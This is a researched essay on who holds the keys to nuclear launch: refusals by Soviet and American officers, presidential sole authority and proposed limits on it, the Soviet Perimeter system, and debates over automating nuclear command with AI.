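The incident on B-130 looks more like a second key-holder's check than anything on B-59. Burr and Blanton take the account from a book by Peter Huchthausen, an American veteran of the crisis. When Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, the security officer objected that they lacked the necessary permission. He was checking authority, not judging whether an attack was wise. But Shumkov had given the order to impress the political officer, and he later told his subordinates that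 he never intended to fire, "because we would go up with it if we did", so the objection may not have prevented a launch.

If Ketov's version of events on B-59 is right, Arkhipov's role was different again, because he recognised that the captain, Savitsky, had the facts wrong. He had no order from above to check and no need to argue about whether a nuclear attack would be justified. He could see the mistake because he was still on the tower. An officer below, hearing the same gunfire as Savitsky, might well have agreed with the captain. A rule requiring a second signature would have helped only if the second person had better information.

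Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident involving exhausted men and failing equipment. A vote among officers offers little protection against that. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, put more weight on deliberate use, concluding that poor communications and broken equipment might have led the captains to consider it more than once.

### The disputed order on Okinawa

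John Bordne was a mechanic in a squadron that operated nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles on Okinawa. In 2015 he told a meeting at the United Nations that his crew received a coded order on 28 October 1962 to launch its four missiles. Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* reports both his story and the objections to it.

In Bordne's account, the codes matched. The launch officer, Captain William Bassett, opened a pouch containing the launch keys and the missiles' targets, and the crew saw that only one missile was aimed at Russia. They could not see why other countries should be hit and refused to launch. A lieutenant at another site was proceeding with his own launch, so Bassett sent two airmen with pistols to stop that crew. Bordne suggested that the major who had sent the order might have made a mistake. Bassett asked the major to confirm or cancel it, and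 a few seconds later the major nervously told the crews to stand down.

If this happened, a mistaken order passed the code check, and the crew stopped it by using their own judgement. They could do so only because they knew the targets, which is the detail other missile veterans find least believable. Dave Cooper, who maintained the missiles' engines on Okinawa, said there was no way Bordne could have known the targets.

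Stars and Stripes interviewed six other airmen from the Okinawa sites who disputed the story, and the Air Force said its historians had found no record of the incident. Gene Stirewalt, whose team reviewed the launch crews' work, remembered three alerts during his shift that day but said a near-launch would have left his team "neck-deep" in the investigation. The Japanese news agency Kyodo had reported that an unnamed crewmate confirmed Bordne's account, but the man told Stars and Stripes that he had been in the power room and had heard nothing about a launch order until Bordne told him decades later.

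George Mindling, a former Mace technician who served in Germany, left Bordne's story out of an earlier book on the missiles because he could not corroborate it. *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025) quotes a launch officer who served on Okinawa in 1965 and 1966. The officer said that crews had no launch keys or target information. The only keys he mentioned opened the bookcase where the crew kept its authentication cards. His testimony weakens Bordne's account, though procedures could have changed after 1962.

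Bordne also remembered the missile force going to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest American alert level. Mindling found no evidence of this, and added that the change would have made no difference because the Mace missiles were always on quick-reaction alert. He concluded that Bordne had exaggerated, quite possibly because his memory had faded, but accepted that something unusual may have happened on that shift. Another veteran, Larry Havemann, thought the supposed launch order could have been a misinterpreted message.

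Official files may not settle the matter. Scott Sagan told Stars and Stripes that a mention in the squadron's history would strongly confirm the story, but that its absence would not strongly disprove it, since organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. A misread message is plausible, but the only support for the keys, the target list and the armed standoff is Bordne's account.

### Stanislav Petrov had no key

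Stanislav Petrov, who is often mentioned alongside Arkhipov, was not a key-holder, and nobody had ordered him to launch. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. A satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to assess the warning and told his superiors it was false. He explained to the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

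Petrov's role came before any launch order, since his report would have helped Soviet leaders decide whether to give one. His job was to judge the warning, whereas a missile crew receives an order after someone else has judged it. His superiors might also have rejected the warning without him, particularly when ground radars failed to detect any missiles a few minutes later. His case shows how valuable a sceptical person can be in a warning centre, but it is not evidence of what a second key-holder would do.

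### Partners in Milgram's laboratory

There are few real cases, and the nearest experimental evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's studies, described in his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974). Each participant believed he was helping with research on learning. An experimenter told him to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up through 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks.

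Milgram also tried versions with partners. In one, two actors posed as fellow participants and shared the work with the real participant, who pressed the switches. One actor quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter told the real participant to continue without them. In another version, an actor pressed the switches while the real participant did a supporting task.

| Version | Participant's task | Continued to 450 volts |
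|---|---|---|
| No partners | Gives the shocks | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Two partners obey | Gives the shocks | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Two partners refuse | Gives the shocks | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| A partner gives the shocks | Supporting task | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

Obedient partners made little difference, and the gap of three people could be due to chance. When two partners refused, most people changed their behaviour. Participants in the last version were like a technician who prepares a missile but does not fire it. Almost all of them carried on with the supporting task, which weakens the old argument that a submarine launch is safe because it needs so many people.

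A missile officer has only one partner in his capsule, however, and that partner's refusal may not be enough to sway him. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. When participants worked alone, 28 of 40 (70 per cent) were ready to go on past that point. Among those who first watched one other person refuse, 19 of 30 (63 per cent) were ready to go on. The difference could easily be due to chance.

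Milgram's participants were untrained volunteers who could leave without punishment. Launch officers have practised the procedure many times, face discipline if they refuse, and cannot hear their victims, all of which should make them more obedient. But they would also know that turning the keys could kill millions of people, which no laboratory can imitate. Milgram's percentages are therefore almost no help in estimating how many crews would refuse.

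The effect may still run in the same direction here, since an open refusal gives others an example to follow. But missile crews sit in separate capsules, so an officer who refused could influence the other crews in his squadron only if they knew about it.

### Why refusals are hard to count

The submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years. Other cases may have stayed secret in countries whose archives are closed, since a man who had disobeyed an order would have little reason to talk about it. There is also a bias towards overcounting, because campaigners and journalists look for people who saved the world, and a dramatic story can spread before anyone has found a second witness.

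Even a full list would not show how often crews would refuse a genuine launch order. No crew has received one, so nobody knows whether one in a thousand would refuse or one in three, and drills cannot measure this.

In the better-supported cases, Arkhipov on B-59 and Petrov, people could have mistakenly concluded that an attack was under way. Each man had grounds to doubt the attack and was free to say so. Neither had to decide whether to obey a valid order from his country's leader that he thought was wrong, and there is no public evidence that any second key-holder has faced that decision.

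## Why can one president order a launch alone?

A Minuteman launch normally requires two crews and a submarine launch requires several officers, but the US president alone can give the order. Other officials can advise the president, verify his identity and refuse a plainly illegal order, but he does not need their approval. President Truman reserved the decision for himself in 1945 to keep it from the military, and his successors kept it largely because missiles left so little time to consult anyone.

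### What other people can do about an order

Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, distinguishes two cases. In one, the military wakes the president because an attack seems to be on its way. In the other, the president wakes the military to raise the idea of a nuclear strike himself. The procedure is much the same in both, but the president is short of time only when an attack is incoming.

Most of the president's options exist long before a crisis. Each president keeps or replaces written guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve, and planners turn it into strike options. Lawyers check these against the law of armed conflict, which requires an attack to be necessary, to distinguish between military targets and civilians, and to be proportionate. An option's legality can depend on the situation. A given Russian attack would make only some of the options in the president's book legal,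 according to Inkstick's *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use but Need More*.

In an emergency conference, the head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could add their views if the president asked and they could be reached. The president could also request a strike that is not among the prepared options. Planners can put together a small one fairly quickly, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons.

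Blair and colleagues write that a duty officer at the command centre reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from his card, before the centre sends his order to the crews.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in a September 2021 memorandum that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. He would join the conference to help authenticate the order and ensure that the president was "fully informed". Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service.

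Officers must still refuse an unlawful order, but launch crews know too little to recognise one, so any refusal would have to come from the command centre or the head of Strategic Command.

General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called without warning, he would have said he needed more information and asked why they were having the conversation, rather than saying no. In November 2017, at the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976, Senator Ben Cardin asked him what would happen if the president ignored advice that a strike was illegal. Kehler said he would tell the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed, but when Cardin asked what would happen next, he answered, "Well, I don't know."

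The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Disobeying a lawful order can be punished by five years' confinement in peacetime and by death in wartime, so an officer who is unsure whether the president's order is lawful has a strong reason to obey it.

Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear policy for the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president who went mad on an ordinary day. He saw much less protection against one who behaved erratically during a war, when almost any strike is easier to justify. He said a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. The president would have to show that the strike would save those lives, but no court would examine the claim before the launch.

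### How Truman took control

Truman had little to do with the order that led to the bombing of Hiroshima. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall approved it. It directed the air force to bomb one of four listed cities once the weather allowed, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's role "one of noninterference".

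On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had also just offered to surrender, which probably influenced him.

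The temporary halt became a rule. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the military to take custody of the bombs. Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks, so civilian custody was his only physical safeguard. That September the National Security Council adopted a policy that left the decision to use the bomb to the president.

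The rule excluded allies as well as generals. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, in effect a 2-of-2 rule between governments. That agreement lapsed with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In late 1950, after Truman spoke of possibly using nuclear weapons in Korea, Prime Minister Clement Attlee travelled to Washington to ask for a written promise to consult Britain. Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. In 1962 the United States and Britain promised to consult their NATO allies, but only "if time permits".

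Speed only later became a reason for sole authority. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, so a president would have had time to consult others. By 1957 it needed two hours, and missiles soon cut the time to minutes. Truman had adopted the rule to make nuclear weapons harder to use, but it now helped a president use them quickly. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, and that "history had given him this power."

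Relying on one person also creates a single point of failure. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the identity card still in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered it. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months. A president without his card may struggle to prove who he is. The greater danger is that an attack kills him or cuts him off before he can give an order.

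### Why Eisenhower gave some of it away

In the 1950s, fear of decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders who can order a launch, led the United States to give military commanders more authority to use nuclear weapons. The country had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a president's order to the forces. At a meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him, and asked whether he would not use every weapon he had.

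That April, Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that also allowed certain commanders to respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to contact him. He helped to draft the limits because he worried about giving commanders too much freedom.

Kennedy left these instructions in force, although McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, warned him about them within days of his inauguration. Bundy wrote that a commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

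From 1957 to 1968, a more extreme set of standing orders, code-named Furtherance, called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The orders applied even if China had no part in the attack. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson urged him to revise them, and he did. One change required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

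Later presidents withdrew more of these powers. The last formal one let the commander of North American air defence use low-yield weapons under strict conditions, and seems to have ended in 1992. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also made it less likely that commanders would have to act without the president.

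In k-of-n terms, predelegation moved the United States from a 1-of-1 rule towards a 1-of-*n* rule. It did not check the president's judgement, because he could still order a launch without the commanders.

### Doubts about the president himself

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a missile trainee, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force said he did not need to know, and later discharged him. Its position had some logic, since an enemy might doubt that a force would launch if each of its officers tried to assess the president first. But nobody higher in the chain of command had the job of assessing the president either.

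A year later Defense Secretary James Schlesinger apparently had the same worry. As Watergate brought down Richard Nixon, Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, recalled knowing nothing about this at the time and asked who had really been in charge.

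In January 2021, after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the Capitol, Milley told the officers involved in nuclear command to call him if the president ordered a launch. He also called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. His instruction to the officers changed the procedure less than Schlesinger's had, because the chairman would normally join the conference anyway, while Schlesinger had added a new step.

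Neither man had the authority to stop a launch. An officer who phoned Schlesinger or Milley and heard him object would have had to choose between that objection and the president's order. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, call a safeguard that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing "unreliable" and bad for the constitution. Truman had wanted to stop officers from deciding on nuclear use, and an informal check like this gives part of that decision back to them.

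### The case for one decider

Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, defends sole authority mainly on the grounds that deterrence requires an enemy to believe the United States can act quickly and in secret. If 535 members of Congress had to agree, they might leak the plan, argue too long or fail to decide, and an enemy might try to exploit the delay. Doubts about American resolve could also make blackmail easier and lead allies who rely on American protection to build their own nuclear weapons.

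Whitlark adds that presidents have repeatedly found ways around Congress's power to declare war since 1945, so a new law might not bind them. Lawyers already take part in planning, and the Constitution's 25th Amendment provides a way to replace an unfit president. She would rather train presidents in nuclear decisions, have officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime, and let Congress use its control of the budget to demand consultation.

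Sole authority also keeps the decision with a civilian whom voters can remove. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, even Blair, a persistent critic, credited the procedure with taking launch authority out of the military's hands. A second official with a veto would probably be unelected.

All three witnesses at the 2017 hearing said the system already had safeguards and urged caution about changing it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Feaver, one of the three, said a president would need "lots of people cooperating with him" and that their questions would slow him down.

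*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record shows little about the effect of sole authority, because deterrence might have worked just as well if first use had required a second official's consent, and no president since 1945 is known to have ordered a strike that a second official could have stopped.

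The argument from speed is strong when missiles are on their way and much weaker when the United States would strike first. Defenders of sole authority can answer that the two cases are hard to separate. An enemy may seem to be hours from launching, or an ally may be losing a conventional war and counting on an American nuclear threat. A rule that slowed the president in either situation would weaken deterrence somewhat, though probably less than a rule that delayed retaliation.

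### What the proposed reforms would change

| Reform | Surprise attack | First use | Legality | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary and attorney general certify the order | Does not apply | Either can hold up the order | Attorney general rules before launch | Could slow a strike on an enemy about to attack |
| Congress must approve first use | Does not apply once two officials confirm a nuclear strike | Banned without express approval | Clear statute, but a president may call it unconstitutional | Weakens first-use threats made on behalf of allies |
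| Second official must consent to every launch | Could block retaliation | One more person can refuse | No legal test; constitutional doubts | Gives an enemy another person to kill |
| No launch on warning | President waits for the attack to land | No limit | No change | Depends on forces that survive, mainly submarines |

In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Betts and Waxman propose that the defense secretary certify that a launch order really came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. They argue that certification would strengthen a president's control as well as limit it, because it would guard against a hacker's false order or a rogue aide with the briefcase. It would also give officers legal grounds to resist if the attorney general refused to certify an order. The executive branch could adopt the procedure itself, or Congress could require it.

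But the president can dismiss either official, so a determined president could remove one who objected and look for a more compliant replacement. That would at least take time and alert other people. Officials would also have to define the "conditions of enemy attack" that exempt an order. A pre-emptive strike, launched because an enemy seems about to attack, is the hardest case, since speed may matter and the evidence may be wrong.

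The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, backed by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would forbid spending federal money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike.

The bill's definition of first use may be broader than its sponsors intended. It covers any nuclear attack made before the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or certain allies. Missiles still in flight might not count as a strike, in which case the bill would also ban launching on warning. Read literally, it would require both officials' confirmation even for retaliation, and so would ban retaliation if one of them had died and nobody had replaced him.

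In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair described another gap. If Congress authorised nuclear use at the start of a war, its approval would not stop a president from making an ill-judged decision to use nuclear weapons years later. Whether Congress can limit the president's power at all is unresolved, according to the Congressional Research Service work listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*.

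The simplest reform would require a second official to agree to every launch. War on the Rocks notes that many other nuclear states give a defence minister or military chief an important role, though the details are often unclear. Knight-Boyle objects that the official might be dead, out of reach or unable to agree with the president, and that a presidential appointee would be a poor check.

Letting any one of several officials give the second consent would reduce the risk that nobody was available to give it. If each of three officials had a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable, all three would be unavailable only one time in 8,000, provided that one attack did not kill them together. But a larger group would also make it easier to find somebody who would say yes. If each official had an even chance of approving a reckless order, a president who could ask all three would get consent 87.5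 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if he could ask only one.

William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina would give the president more time to decide rather than require a second person to approve a launch. They recommend taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on warning, so that a false alarm could not trigger a war. Weaver replied that Minuteman guidance systems often fail when technicians switch them back on, and that in a crisis the United States and Russia might race to put their missiles back on alert. Even if the reform worked, a president could still order first use alone.

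In 1981 Roger Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, suggested that the president should have to kill someone before ordering a launch. A volunteer would carry the code in a capsule next to his heart and follow the president with a large knife. Fisher wanted the president to face one death directly before causing millions more. He reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified, because having to kill someone might distort the president's judgement and he might never order a launch. The volunteer would have no say, so the president would still decide alone. Killing the volunteer would be just as hard before retaliating, and an enemy might gamble that the president could not do it.

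### The position in 2025 and 2026

Markey and Lieu first introduced their bill in 2016, when Barack Obama was president, according to the Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear* (2017). The 2019 version had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate. The latest Senate version, from January 2025, started with six co-sponsors and went to the Foreign Relations Committee. The House version went to two committees, and WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) records no later action.

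The Congressional Research Service lists three other proposals in the same Congress. Representative Scott Peters's bill would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Another would commit the United States not to use nuclear weapons first. The third would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, but would not give Congress a veto.

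Dumbacher thinks the bills to restrict first strikes are unlikely to advance, although a poll found that 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. The executive branch has shown no sign of giving up sole authority, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in its 2024 report on nuclear strategy. The Congressional Research Service still describes it as the rule.

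## Can a machine hold a key in nuclear command?

Simple machines already hold keys in nuclear command. PALs and strong links block a weapon until they receive the right input, but neither assesses whether a launch is justified. Perimeter, the Soviet last-resort system, is the closest any state is known to have come to automating that judgement. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to act before it would launch anything.

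### How Perimeter worked

From the late 1960s the Soviet Union planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough to make launching on warning attractive. The plan would fail if the attack killed everyone who could give the order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to address this problem. It went on duty in 1985, after Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had worked on its faults, according to a tribute in West Hawaii Today (2012).

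Soviet leaders had to activate the system first. In peacetime, their forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the General Secretary would hold a conference call, probably with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from their briefcases. This opened the channels that carry launch orders and authorised a reserve command post to issue an order under certain conditions. The preliminary command launched nothing by itself, so the leaders could send it on weaker evidence than a launch would require.

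Blair (1993) writes in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the General Staff's message to a special radio station contained part of the unlock codes, which the staff normally kept from lower levels. The people at the station could not have started a war before the message arrived.

Sensors then monitored for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. Soviet insiders later mentioned detectors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. Combining signals was safer than relying on any one of them, because an earthquake would shake the ground without producing a flash or radiation.

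If both conditions were met, the station would assemble a launch order with unlock codes and send it through a buried antenna to rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmit launch signals directly to the missiles, which would fire without any action by their local crews.

In a test on 13 November 1984, the General Staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad. A communications rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the test but did not at first recognise what it was.

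### Who made the last decision?

Two Soviet insiders gave the same American interviewer opposite answers to this question. One was General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, records him saying in December 1992 that the system would launch every remaining missile with "no need for anyone to push a button". He added that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

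Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed this automatic trigger. His director and a senior party official approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down, and it "was never realized". Surikov said Korobushin was the adviser who recommended rejecting it.

Blair's version falls between the two. He wrote that a small team had to be present, but only to carry out mechanical procedures. David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote the tribute to Yarynich, gives the officers a larger role, describing a handful of them in concrete spheres deep underground who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, the Independent's review of his book, reports that the Soviet leadership dropped a fully automatic version, known as Dead Hand, and relied on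 "relatively junior duty officers" instead.

Podvig writes that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers had. He cites Soviet documents on a 1980s proposal to switch on an automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy about it. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. RAND, an American research organisation, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. This description is compatible with Podvig's account, because officers in a bunker could also launch without such commands.

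The accounts that favour human control are less independent than they look. Yarynich gave Blair key details, spoke to Hoffman, and wrote the book Podvig relies on for much of the procedure. Surikov and the Soviet documents provide separate evidence that the automatic trigger was designed and then rejected. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the failure of his own project. Korobushin was explaining why an American plan to attack Soviet leaders would have been futile, which may have encouraged him to describe the system at its most formidable.

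If the majority is right, Perimeter was a partly automated form of predelegation. The leaders consented in advance, the sensors determined whether the conditions had been met, and the officers held the last key. Blair compared it with American predelegation, which used "less technical gadgetry" and gave more people the power to launch.

Perimeter also removed key-holders. Its communications rockets bypassed the officers at launch sites, any of whom could have refused, so a few people in one bunker replaced many crews across the country. Podvig reports that Soviet designers studied how many people should take part in a launch decision. They wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though it is hard to see how they could have tested this.

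The system had one safety advantage. A leader who doubted a warning could send the preliminary command and wait for explosions, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if he died. An American president who wants to launch before an attack lands has only the warning to go on.

Waiting did not remove the danger of a mistake. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they took it for an accident. If the same explosion had cut their communications after they activated Perimeter, the duty officers would have had to make that judgement themselves, with very little information.

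Russia seems to have kept Perimeter. According to a Russian news headline reproduced in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, the system has been modernised. The officers' current role is not publicly known.

### Are automated threats more believable?

Yarynich told Hoffman that it was "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. A state might also advertise an automatic system for a more aggressive purpose, to make its nuclear threats more believable. Such threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would bring retaliation, partly because a person can always back down at the last moment. A computer would not take the retaliation into account unless its programmers had designed it to.

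The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other must do so to avoid a crash. Automating a launch would work similarly by removing the key-holder who might refuse.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the first version he did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In some cases Putin kept control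 of the launch, while in others he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO attack. The text added that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was on.

Members of the public saw either the automated or the human-controlled threat. The members of Parliament saw both, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into groups. In the first study, participants in the automated group read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later studies dropped that sentence, which made any difference harder to find.

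| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
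| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35 per cent of participants thought Russian nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, and 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for defending Estonia with missiles or aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, since they made participants more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

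The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. They gave nearly the same chance of a Russian nuclear attack under human control (38.5 per cent) as under automation (39.1 per cent), yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automatic system gave them a better excuse for backing down. With 117 participants, the nine-point difference in willingness amounts to about ten MPs, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

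Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) simplify their findings when they introduce them in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Among MPs, automation made the threat more credible only when compared with the vague warning.

The scenario also gave automation an advantage it might not have in a real crisis, because participants knew that the system was on. Automation works as a threat only if the other side believes that no human still holds a key. A real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a hidden override, and he would have trouble proving that he had not.

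### The case for an American Dead Hand

In a 2019 article, the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They wrote that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were reducing the time available to answer a first strike, so an enemy might destroy the American command system before the president could respond. They have since returned to the argument in a second article.

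Their premise is reasonable, because sole authority depends on one person surviving and being able to communicate. Supporters of AI also point out that it can process far more sensor data in a few minutes than people can. If it made warnings more accurate, it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But AI could improve the warning system without having the power to launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz collect the main objections. Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so designers would have to train an automated system largely on simulations and guesses. Automated systems have also failed in fields where there was much more experience to draw on. A flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and in 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Unlike those market losses,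 the destruction of a city could not be reversed.

Hackers are another danger, because they might trigger a launch or disable the system so that their own side could strike safely. In war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, players with military, government or academic experience often used a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command when one was available. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could do so launched a nuclear attack. Cutting a system off from the internet does not make it safe, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz showed.

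The proposal also conflates two problems, responding quickly and surviving the loss of the leadership. Perimeter dealt with the second by waiting for explosions, so it did not need to outrun a missile. The United States can already retaliate from submarines after an attack on Washington, and it could give commanders limited authority in advance, as Eisenhower did. Predelegation has serious risks, but a commander can notice when a situation makes no sense.

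### What states have promised

Several governments have rejected automatic launch. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States among the states that have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Russia, the only state known to have put a partly automatic launch system on duty, is not on their list.

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge the same year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's decision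 requires positive human action.

The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves room for AI in everything that comes before. The 2022 pledges also cover the actions that inform a decision. None of these texts specifies how much a person must do, so an officer who had ten seconds to approve a computer's conclusion would technically be in the loop.

Another American law, passed for 2022, requires the defense secretary to conduct a fail-safe review of nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023). The law requires a search for dangers and sets no rule about human control, but the review covers the parts of the process that the statement by Biden and Xi leaves out.

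Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Other countries would also have to be able to check these safeguards. That would be harder than counting missile silos from space, because a foreign government cannot see whether a general has been reading a computer's advice.

### Advice from a machine that has no key

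Critics of AI in nuclear command worry that a human key means little if a machine has already shaped the warning, the options and the time available. An early example was VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike but had no power to launch weapons. Soviet officials fed it mainly information that fitted their belief in American aggression, so its output tended to confirm that belief. Schwartz and Horowitz, drawing on a 1990 American intelligence review, write that this bias contributed to the 1983 war scare, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

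People may also trust a computer too readily (automation bias). Stanislav Petrov doubted the satellite alarm of 1983 because he could see that it showed only five missiles. A modern system might have combined the satellite and radar data with intelligence reports and given him one figure, such as a 94 per cent chance of an attack. That figure would have drawn on more information, but he would not have seen that the sources disagreed.

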